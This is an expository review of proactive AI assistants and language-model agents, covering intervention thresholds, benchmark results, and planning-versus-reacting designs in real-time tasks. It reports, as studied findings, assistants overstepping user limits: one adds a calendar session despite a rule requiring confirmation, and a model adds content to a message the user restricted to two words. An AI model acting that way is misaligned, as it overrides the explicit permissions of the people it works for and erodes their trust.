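The agent should act if EU(A) is greater than EU(¬A). Let B = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and C = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), the loss from acting when the user doesn't. The two expected utilities are equal when pB = (1 − p)C, which gives the threshold

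p\* = C / (B + C).

Suppose opening the calendar saves two minutes if the user wants it and wastes one minute if not. The threshold is then 1/(2 + 1), or 33 per cent. The table shows the threshold in different circumstances, with B and C in minutes.

| Situation | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the calendar | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| The same, when the user is concentrating on something else | 2 | 6 | 75% |
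| The same, when the user is in a hurry and needs the calendar more | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Sending a reply that takes 20 minutes to put right if it is wrong | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Sending a reply that nobody can put right, with a loss equal to 495 minutes | 5 | 495 | 99% |

An action that the user cannot undo therefore needs much stronger evidence, even if it saves no more time than one they can.

Asking the user is a third option. It is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the help, and much better if they don't. Suppose asking before sending the reply in the fourth row gains four minutes if the user wants it sent and loses one if not. Asking is better than doing nothing when 4p > 1 − p, which means p is above 20 per cent. Acting is better than asking when 5p − 20(1 − p) > 4p − (1 − p), which means p is above 95 per cent, so the assistant should ask when p is between 20 and 95 per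 cent.

If the user is busy and each question takes two more minutes of their time, the thresholds become 60 and 85 per cent. The assistant then asks less often, but it also sends replies without approval on weaker evidence. Horvitz's rule is working as intended here, but a user might well object to the result.

The rule also depends on an accurate p. Horvitz initially trained LookOut on about 500 emails that concerned scheduling and 500 that did not. If only one in ten of a user's emails concerned scheduling, probabilities learned from an even split could be too high. LookOut could continue learning from the user's own behaviour, and users could set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz did not report how often users welcomed the program's offers.

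Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before they wanted scheduling help, so the assistant LookOut waited longer before offering it for those emails. Waiting may also give an assistant more evidence about what the user wants, a benefit left out of a comparison between acting now and not acting.

More recent systems use similar thresholds. *PRISM* (2026) bases its threshold on the probability that the user needs help and the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed opportunity, and uses slower reasoning only for some decisions. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) lets whoever deploys the assistant choose the acceptable number of false alarms. It argues that a false alarm interrupts a conversation that needed no help, while a miss leaves the user no worse off than without the assistant. This seems right for an occasional hint, but not for reminders the user has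 come to rely on.

### Timers, scheduled checks and events

A language model produces nothing until a program calls it, so an assistant that acts without being asked still needs something to start it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a search for useful work can start: a user's request, an outside event, or the agent's own periodic review.

A timer is the simplest way to start a review. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that checks the user's recent activity every 15 seconds by default. That is 240 checks an hour, and the language model has to process the activity history each time, even if it then offers nothing. A scheduled check, such as reviewing the calendar at seven every morning, uses far less computation but misses anything urgent that happens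 between checks.

With an event subscription, another program notifies the assistant when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. The assistant can respond immediately without having to keep checking. But it receives no notification when something fails to happen, so it needs a timer or a scheduled check to detect, for example, that a colleague has not replied by Friday.

Liu, Zhang and their co-workers replaced the language model's frequent checks with a small separate model. The small model represents the user's activity as a network of events, files, applications and web pages, and decides after each event whether to call the language model and which items to point it to. Each decision took about 11 milliseconds on a server. They tested the system with 14 language models, and it improved the suggestions of all of them. With Qwen3-8B, the share of suggestions that an automatic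 judge accepted rose from 15 to 57 per cent. Choosing when to call the language model added only about three points to the overall score. Most of the average improvement came from other parts of the system, such as its choice of relevant items and its prompt.

### How well assistants judge when to step in

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the desktop assistant and a test called ProactiveBench. The test gives a model a record of someone's computer use and has it either suggest a task or stay silent. It contains 233 events from coding, writing and daily life. A second model, which Lu and colleagues trained on people's judgements, predicts whether the user would have accepted the result.

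The judge rejected 52 per cent of GPT-4o's suggestions, 55 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 65 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. This false-alarm rate was still about 50 per cent for the two models that Lu and colleagues trained for the task. It does not measure how often a model interrupted someone who needed no help. Common faults included offering help before the user's aim was clear and responding to someone who was only switching between windows.

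GPT-4o became more cautious when it could revise its suggestions after feedback from the judge. Its false-alarm rate fell to 45 per cent, but its recall, the share of needs it handled correctly, also fell, from 98 to 57 per cent.

A false-alarm rate of 50 per cent can be acceptable. With the calendar figures above, a suggestion that users accept half the time gains them half a minute on average. The same rate would be disastrous for replies that nobody can take back. Judging an assistant therefore requires knowing what it did as well as how often people rejected it.

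*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) later extended testing to problems that an agent has to find by searching many documents. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 20 people assess 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 invented scenarios. A model could search a person's email, calendar, files and other records, then do nothing, give a reminder, prepare something or carry out an action. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of each model's responses.

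| Model | Did not intervene | Failed to help when needed | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 0 | 28 | 19 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 30 |

People rejected about 47 per cent of interventions across all ten models, and 28 per cent even for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 3,575 responses they rejected, 61 per cent came too early or went too far.

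The two best models were also the most likely to do nothing. Pei and colleagues compared the two Gemini models at 623 identical moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than the other, but its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. It gained six points from its additional interventions but lost 21 by acting when it should have held back. Between two Qwen models, however, the one that intervened more did better, so holding back is not always an improvement.

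Models that searched the records more tended to do better. People accepted 59 per cent of reminders when the model had read relevant files or database records, and 41 per cent when it had not. But models did not always act correctly on the information they found. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. Qwen3.8-27B sent only the two permitted words, and the assessor accepted its response.

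Only one person judged each response, and the assessors had similar backgrounds, so some of these verdicts may reflect personal taste. The scenarios were also written to contain needs, so the results do not show how often such assistants would bother people in ordinary use.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give someone enough time to solve a problem alone. A small model played a student working on mathematics, faulty code or brain teasers. Four larger models played teachers who read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once. They stepped in during 90 per cent of trials, on average after seeing only 18 per cent of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98 per cent of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

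The student got 57 per cent of the problems wrong without help, so a teacher with little other evidence had some reason to expect that help would be useful, but it should have waited for more. When the teachers could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was correct, they stepped in on 54 per cent of trials, and on fewer than 3 per cent of those where the student had succeeded. Early help corrected the student's answer in about a quarter of cases and spoiled a correct one in about 5 per cent. On brain teasers, 25 people playing the teacher intervened less often and later than the models, and tended to give hints where the models gave whole solutions.

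More reasoning does not always make a model better at deciding when to help. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a model correctly decided that someone with several browser tabs open needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it speculated that the person was suffering from information overload and decided to help.

### Initiative, consent and attention

The main argument for initiative is that people cannot request help with a problem they have not noticed. A traveller who has forgotten that their passport is about to expire will not ask to be reminded. An assistant can also work while its user is asleep. In Oh and colleagues' study, 30 people read descriptions of such assistants. They accepted correct help only 27 per cent of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted overnight work 98 per cent of the time, even though it would need correcting in the morning.

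One objection is that an assistant has to observe its user to detect a need, and the user may not have consented. Lu and colleagues, whose monitoring software recorded keyboard and mouse use and the web pages people visited, acknowledged that this raised privacy concerns. Users can at least agree to be monitored, but the people who write to them usually have no say.

Consent to being observed is also different from consent to an action. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an assistant always to get confirmation before adding anything to their calendar. Two days after last asking for confirmation, the assistant adds a revision session without asking. The session is useful and conflicts with nothing. Among participants who read logs of this kind, trust fell by an average of 1.9 points on a five-point scale when an assistant stopped respecting such a preference, and rose by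 only 1.3 when it started respecting one again. The assistants were imaginary, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain.

Current models often misjudge how independently a user wants them to act. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in simulations lasting seven to ten days. Claude Opus 5 performed best, but its level of independence matched the user's preference only 52 per cent of the time.

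Horvitz's rule can represent a missing permission as a larger loss from acting, but a high enough probability that the user wants the result would still justify the action. If an agent must always ask first, its designer should remove unapproved actions from the options before comparing their utilities, much as Bratman and colleagues' filter removes options that conflict with a plan.

The other objection is that suggestions from many programs can together take up too much of the user's attention. Suppose ten programs each make three suggestions a day, and the user wants half of them. If a wanted suggestion saves two minutes and an unwanted one wastes one, the user gains 15 minutes a day. But if 30 interruptions break the user's concentration so much that each unwanted one wastes four minutes, the user loses 30 minutes a day. Each program might still calculate that its own three suggestions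 were worthwhile, because it doesn't include the effect of the other programs' interruptions.

Saving suggestions for a quieter time reduces interruptions. In Oh and colleagues' study, 64 per cent of participants preferred the assistant to do the work overnight, even when immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and would not have put a deadline at risk. But someone still has to review the results, and at ten minutes each, ten tasks would take up an hour and 40 minutes of the next morning.

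## How language-model agents divide effort between planning and reacting

A language-model agent has to divide its effort on a task between planning and acting. A language model reasons by writing text in small pieces called tokens, often about as long as a short word. Each token takes time and computation, so the number of tokens an agent writes before it acts is a rough measure of how much it deliberates.

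### Reasoning before every action, or planning first

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons before it acts. The program that runs the agent gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and names one action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

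In a plan-then-execute loop, the model first writes a plan for the whole task. The agent then carries out the steps one by one, and the model plans again only if the program prompts it to.

Suppose a language model directs the hospital courier robot on a delivery that takes 30 actions, and naming each action takes 10 tokens. If the model uses ReAct and writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each action, the delivery uses 6,300 tokens. If it instead writes a single 600-token plan at the start, the delivery uses 900. But if staff shut a fire door after the tenth action, the ReAct agent can choose a detour at its next step, while the planning agent follows its outdated plan until a check fails.

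A ReAct agent therefore resembles the cautious agents of Tileworld, and a plan-then-execute agent resembles the bold ones. The resemblance isn't exact, because ReAct lets the agent reconsider at each step but doesn't ensure that it will. A model can write "continue to the laboratory" before every action without reconsidering its route.

Agents that choose one action at a time can also get stuck. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that carry out tasks on websites. Nearly half of the runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled partway, for example because the agent repeated actions that achieved nothing. Giving Gemini models explicit subgoals during the task raised their success rate by about 10 percentage points.

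Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Gemma3-12B, with rewards for reaching intermediate milestones, and its success rate rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. An earlier training method, WebRL, had reached 38.4 per cent with another open model, so the milestone rewards may account for only a small part of the improvement.

### The benefit and cost of a new plan

Between the two loops lies a range of designs in which the agent plans every few steps. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, described the choice as a comparison between a benefit and a cost. At step *t* the agent has a context c, which contains its recent observations and actions, and a plan from earlier. The benefit of writing a new plan, which they call the planning advantage, is

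A_plan(c) = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)].

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the given plan from now on, and E averages over the new plans the model might write. The cost is

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

C_tokens is proportional to the length of the plan. C_latency is the loss from delay while the model writes. These terms follow the same logic as Russell and Wefald's value of deliberation. C_noise is the loss from changing course too often, which Paglieri and colleagues express as

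C_noise = k f (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, planning at every step (f = 1) gives an instability cost of 0.4k, while planning every fourth step gives 0.1k. An agent with better plans, at Q = 0.9, could plan at every step for the same 0.1k. Paglieri and colleagues did not measure Q or calculate this term during training, so the formula is a proposed explanation of their results and not something they tested directly.

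They first varied how often Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, planned while playing two games. In Crafter, which resembles Minecraft, the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. In POGS, the player searches a network of connected points for a target and can see only nearby connections. They ran each setting 100 times. The table shows the results for Crafter.

| How often the agent plans | Average reward | Tokens written |
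|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

In this game, an agent that planned every four steps earned about 9 per cent more than one that planned at every step, and used less than a third of the tokens. It earned about 10 per cent more than an agent that never planned but used some 20 times as many tokens, so whether the planning is worthwhile depends on the price of computation. Planning at every step did only slightly better than never planning, so most of its extra tokens were wasted.

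In POGS, the agent that planned at every step was the most likely to return to the point it had just left. This fits the idea of instability, since each new plan can reverse the agent's direction. Agents that never planned also turned back often, even though the formula assigns them no instability cost. Apparently, having a plan helped the agent keep to one direction, but replacing the plan at every step undid this.

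The best planning frequency varied with the model and the game. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, got much worse at Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in POGS with no plan, or with one plan at the start, than with frequent plans. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the game was too simple for the model to need a plan. In Crafter, planning at every step clearly hurt Gemini's performance, partly because the model confused the markers around its plans with those it normally uses for its built-in reasoning. Planning every four steps worked well for one model in one game, but these results don't support it as a general rule.

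### Training a model to choose when to plan

Planning at fixed intervals is also crude, because an agent may need a new plan after two steps or not for twenty. Paglieri and colleagues tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned at every step or not at all. They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages to choose when to plan.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 1,024 games of Crafter played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. One version learned both the plans and the actions, and another learned the same actions without the plans. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model played the game itself, and training strengthened the behaviour that earned more reward. The table also includes models that skipped the first stage.

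| Training | Never plans: reward | Never plans: tokens | Chooses when to plan: reward | Chooses when to plan: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 992 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 505 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both | 0.298 | 878 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without the examples, the model given the option to plan wrote long plans and earned less than the version that never planned. After both stages, the model that chose when to plan earned 30 per cent more than its non-planning counterpart. It also slightly outperformed the 70B model's best result while using 85 per cent fewer tokens. However, only the small model had trained on Crafter, so the comparison doesn't show that well-timed planning can make up for a model's smaller size.

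A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged what happened to the plans. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16 per cent after imitation alone. It replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35 per cent. The remaining plans, about 39 per cent, fell into neither group. In one game the agent sensibly broke off its task to find food. In another it followed a plan to make an item without checking that it had access to the furnace it needed. Shakey's execution program, PLANEX, guarded against such mistakes by checking every condition that the rest of a plan relied on.

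It is unclear how much the trained agent still depended on written plans. When Paglieri and colleagues added a penalty for each token of planning, the agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. Their explanation is that the agents had absorbed much of the planning into their ordinary choice of actions, just as a policy can contain foresight without planning at run time.

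Written plans still let people direct the agent. No agent had collected a diamond, which completes the game, on its own, but the fully trained agent did so after about 20 attempts when it was given a person's plans.

### When the world does not wait

Crafter and POGS pause while the model generates text, so delay does not hurt the agent and C_latency is zero. In an environment that keeps running, an agent that plans for too long may miss its chance to act or end up with an outdated plan.

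*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies how language-model agents divide effort between planning and reacting, using a set of three games called the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that appears and disappears, and must avoid hitting anything. In Overcooked, the player prepares food alongside a partner that follows its own script. If the agent has not produced an action when the game advances, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction or standing still.

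Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens to make the results independent of the hardware. A game advanced one step in the time it would take the model to write between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scored it from 0 to 1.

One study compared two agents, both built on DeepSeek models. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to produce a series of actions and then followed them.

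The reactive agent had trouble with harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one. In one game of Snake, it headed for the nearest food and was trapped three steps later. The planning agent had trouble when time was short. In one game, the snake kept moving while the model was still reasoning about an earlier position, and the finished plan steered it into a wall.

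Wen and colleagues proposed a third agent, AgileThinker, which runs both models in parallel. The planning model reasons continuously. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model receives the latest game state and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses an action. The arrangement resembles layered robot control, except that the fast layer can use unfinished reasoning instead of waiting for a plan. At the hard level, AgileThinker scored 0.50, more than three times the reactive agent's score.

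The next table shows the effect of time pressure at the medium level, with scores averaged over the three games. The second column converts tokens to minutes at about 0.047 seconds per token, the speed Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

| Tokens per game step | Approximate time per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
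| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score dropped sharply as the limit fell from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step, while AgileThinker's declined much more slowly. The reactive agent answered within the limit in every setting, so time pressure did not affect it. Even at the highest pressure, the agent had about three minutes to choose each move, which is extremely slow by human standards. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real clock, with six minutes per step, and AgileThinker again scored highest in all three games.

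AgileThinker uses two models at once, so extra computation might explain some of its advantage. To check this, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns within the same token allowance. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway (compared with 0.84 when the models ran in parallel), 0.58 in Snake (compared with 0.54) and 0.85 in Overcooked (compared with 0.92). All these scores were higher than those of either single agent, so most of the advantage came from combining the two kinds of reasoning.

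The designer still has to decide how much of each step to give the reactive model. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best allowance was about 5,000 in Freeway but about 2,000 in the other two games. The reactive model couldn't use the planner's reasoning if its allowance was too small, but too large an allowance made it start earlier, when the planner had written less.

Simpler ways to combine speed and foresight worked less well. Cutting off R1's reasoning at a fixed limit usually left it without an action. Another method had R1 write a short program to choose the actions. This did very well in Freeway when R1 had at least 16,000 tokens per step, because a program can easily search the possible crossings. At the same difficulty, it never scored above 0.24 in Snake or 0.59 in Overcooked. Such a program is a form of reactive control written by a language model instead of a human designer, and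 it too works only if its author has anticipated the situations that arise.

In most of Wen and colleagues' results, AgileThinker did better than agents with only one kind of reasoning. They describe it as consistently better, but there were exceptions at the extremes. The reactive agent did slightly better in easy games of Freeway and Snake, and the planning agent did better in medium-difficulty games of Snake with 32,000 tokens per step.

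They also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games with 4,000 tokens per step. The reactive agent scored higher than AgileThinker in both Freeway (0.47 to 0.45) and Overcooked (0.52 to 0.45). Each setting used only eight game layouts, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they suggest that a planner may help little when it has very little time.

### Training an agent under time pressure

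AgileThinker's designer fixes the division of time in advance, but the best division can change from one moment to the next. The courier should decide quickly when a child runs in front of it and can think for longer while it waits for a lift. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, therefore trained a single model to judge for itself when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, and versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. Their method has three parts:

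- **Practice in real time.** The game continues while the model reasons, so during training the model loses reward if it takes too long.
- **Observations during reasoning.** When the game changes, the program inserts the new state into the text the model is writing, and the model continues from there. In ordinary training, a model receives a new observation only after it acts.
- **A gradual increase in speed.** Training begins with 1,600 tokens per game step and reduces this every 40 training steps until it reaches the target after 640. For a target of 50 tokens, each reduction is about a fifth.

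The second part resembles the Procedural Reasoning System, where a new event could interrupt a long deliberation. If staff reopen the fire door while the courier is working out a detour, the message arrives mid-reasoning and the courier can abandon the detour at once.

Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Snake to measure what each contributed. The table shows the average reward, out of a maximum of 1. The model was trained on the kinds of task labelled "familiar" but not on the "new" task.

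| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 tokens | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

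Practice in real time helped at every speed. Observations during reasoning helped most with 200 tokens per step. The gradual increase in speed made the largest difference in familiar tasks at the two faster settings, but added only 0.03 in the new task at the fastest setting. The parts may depend on one another, so adding them in a different order could have changed each one's share of the improvement.

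Schneider and colleagues trained their agent in real time and compared it with an AgileThinker built from the same small model but trained in games that paused until it acted. When the time per step fell from 400 to 50 tokens, AgileThinker lost 60 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks and 52 per cent on new ones, while their agent lost 18 and 31 per cent. On new tasks, their agent earned an average of 83 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 18 per cent for AgileThinker.

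This was a difficult test for AgileThinker. In Wen and colleagues' games, its reactive model did best with 2,000 tokens or more per step, but here both models together had at most 400. The two models also had not been trained to work together under time pressure. The comparison is therefore good evidence that training matters, but weaker evidence that one model is better than two. A parallel agent might do better if its designers trained both models for their roles, which neither group tried.

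The clearest evidence for the method comes from how the agents failed. Schneider and colleagues separated *logic errors*, in which the agent makes a wrong move, from *real-time errors*, in which something happens to the agent before it acts. The table gives the percentage of games with each outcome on a new task, in which the frog had to cross the road and return, with 50 tokens per step.

| Training | Real-time error | Logic error | Won |
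|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning cut off at the limit | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| Full real-time method | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

The first agent reasoned for too long in every game. The second always acted in time but often chose badly. The third made some errors of both kinds but won far more often. With 400 tokens per step, however, the agent with the simple cut-off won 97.2 per cent of games, compared with 94.6 per cent for the one with the full method. A fixed limit is therefore enough when it leaves time for the reasoning the task requires.

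The method needs a training world whose speed the trainers can control. They can't slow down a real hospital, so the courier would have to start in a simulation. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledged that they tested one small model in two-dimensional games with a few possible moves, and that their results might not extend further.

### Gaia2: office tasks while the clock runs

Language-model agents also face deadlines in ordinary software. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cabs. The full test contains 1,120 scenarios. Emails and other events arrive regardless of what the agent is doing, and the simulated clock advances while the model writes.

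All the models used a ReAct-style loop, modified so that before each call to the model, the program added any notifications that had arrived since the previous call. The agent could therefore respond to notifications between actions but, unlike Schneider and colleagues' agent, could not receive them while it was reasoning.

Two groups of scenarios are most relevant to reactive behaviour. In the *Adaptability* group, something changes during the task. For example, a user has arranged to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In the *Time* group, the agent must act at the right moment. In one scenario, it must ask the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An automatic checker compares every action that changes something with the actions a human annotator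 specified, and also checks the timing.

The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models in the February 2026 paper. "Execution" scenarios require a long series of actions in the right order. The overall score averages seven groups, four of which are not in the table.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
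| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 20.1 |

As GPT-5 reasoned more, it got better at Adaptability and worse at Time, although both groups test reactive behaviour. More reasoning helps the agent adapt because it has to work out what a change means for the rest of its task. But reasoning also takes time, which makes deadlines harder to meet.

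More reasoning does not always make an agent late. Claude 4 Sonnet's Time score was about the same with and without extended thinking. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

When the Time scenarios were run in a mode where the model's writing took no simulated time, the success rate of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0 to 34.4 per cent, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Delay was therefore the reason GPT-5 failed about a third of the scenarios, but it still failed the other two-thirds without the delay.

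Some of those failures may come from the loop rather than the model, because some scenarios require several actions in a short time and the loop performs one at a time. In a separate test, Froger and colleagues let the agent make several tool calls at once. The agent took less time and used fewer tokens but succeeded no more often.

### How far the results apply to stronger agents

Most of these experiments used models that are small or no longer the best available, and many used games. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The player had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. The game's conditions changed every 25 steps, the player jumped to another square every 50 steps, and its actions occasionally became less reliable.

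GPT-5.2 succeeded in 48 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 26 per cent on the largest, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 50 and 38 per cent. The models did most of their information gathering in the first few steps and then mainly moved, which looks more like planning first and executing afterwards than like regular checking. They still received a view of the nearby squares at every step, so they had some feedback as they moved.

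These scores suggest that newer models still had difficulty in a changing world, but they don't isolate the cause. The game also had hidden rules and false readings, which would have made it hard even if nothing had changed. With 50 games per grid size, a difference of 12 points between two models could easily be due to chance. The game advanced only when the player acted, so it provides no evidence about time pressure.

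Delay should affect a model of any strength, because its effect depends on how much the world changes while the model writes, and a faster model leaves less time for change. In Wen and colleagues' games, a model four times as fast as DeepSeek's could write 16,000 tokens in the time DeepSeek's took to write 4,000. If it reasoned equally well, the planning agent's average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.77 with no change in design. A more capable model whose reasoning was four times as long would lose that advantage, much as GPT-5 missed more deadlines when it reasoned more.

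The best planning frequency is less likely to carry over to other models. In Paglieri and colleagues' formula, a model that writes better plans loses less by replanning often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently from the Llama models in their experiment. Paglieri and colleagues also switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning. Many agents now use models that reason before they answer, even when the program doesn't ask for a plan, and it is unclear how often such a model should also write a separate plan.

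A designer also has to consider whether the agent's environment will change while the agent plans. A program that edits files nobody else is changing can plan for as long as its budget allows, much like the player in Crafter. An agent that responds to a network fault is closer to the player in Freeway.

Another practical obstacle is that AgileThinker's reactive model needs access to the planner's reasoning as it is generated, and Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide this for their models. They tested a reduced version with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Freeway, giving the reactive model only finished plans. With 4,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent. With 16,000 or more, it did no better than the planning agent.

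## Predicting and verifying what an agent will do

People who work alongside an agent may want to predict its next action, the eventual outcome, or how soon it will respond. A porter who meets the hospital courier robot at a junction needs to know which way it will turn. Laboratory staff need to know whether the sample will arrive by 10:30, and ward staff with an urgent request need to know how soon the robot will react. A design that makes one of these easy to predict can make another hard to predict.

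Reactive rules make the next action easy to predict. Anyone can work out what the courier robot will do in any situation by reading its seven teleo-reactive rules. Its response time is also short and easy to bound, because it checks its conditions continuously. The outcome is harder to foresee because it depends on the order in which situations arise. Each rule was sensible, yet a fire door that kept opening and shutting could make the robot keep turning round until its deadline had passed.

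A plan shows the agent's intended actions in advance, but it becomes a less reliable forecast each time the agent replans. If there is a 10 per cent chance each minute that the courier will change its route, the chance that it is still on its original route after seven minutes is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. However, replanning can make the outcome more predictable even when it makes the route less so. In the earlier fire door example, letting the robot switch to the detour made its arrival time easier to predict, because it cut the journey with the door shut from about 30 minutes to 15, much closer to the ten minutes it took with the door open.

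A firmly committed agent's goal is easier to predict than its method. The porter can expect the courier to keep trying to deliver the sample, but may not know which corridor it will use. The Procedural Reasoning System, for example, picked its plan at random by default.

How quickly such an agent responds depends on details of its program. In *Measuring the reactivity of intelligent agent programs*, Zhang (2013) points out that a belief-desire-intention agent can reconsider its current plan only where the program has a condition to check before the next action. Dividing the courier's ten-minute drive into four equal subgoals, each with its own condition, would cut the longest wait from ten minutes to two and a half. Zhang built a tool that calculates a reactivity score from an agent's library of plans.

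### Oscillation

An agent oscillates when it keeps switching between goals of similar value and makes little progress towards either. Suppose the courier robot is midway between Ward 4 and Ward 9, five minutes from each, and their samples are equally important. Every minute it scores each ward, subtracting one point per minute of travel and adjusting for the latest lift report, then heads for the ward with the higher score. The reports alternate, favouring Ward 4 by three points one minute and Ward 9 by three points the next.

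| Minute | Minutes to Ward 4 | Minutes to Ward 9 | Ward 4's lead from distance | Ward 4's lead from lift reports | Total lead | Robot heads for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Ward 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 | −3 | −1 | Ward 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Ward 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | +2 | −3 | −1 | Ward 9 |

The robot will go back and forth for as long as the reports alternate. A switching threshold prevents this. If the robot changes course only when the other ward leads by more than three points, it ignores the one-point lead at minute 1 and reaches Ward 4 at minute 5. Lift reports alone can never make it turn round, because they give the other ward a lead of at most three points.

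The threshold also delays some useful changes of course. Suppose the lift reports are steady, but the sample on Ward 9 becomes more urgent while the robot is driving to Ward 4. Even allowing for the growing distance, Ward 9's lead increases by one point a minute. The threshold makes the robot turn three minutes later than it otherwise would. It then needs three more minutes to drive back over the extra distance, so it arrives at Ward 9 six minutes later. If it reaches Ward 4 first, it doesn't turn at all. A sudden emergency worth 50 points would still make the robot turn at once.

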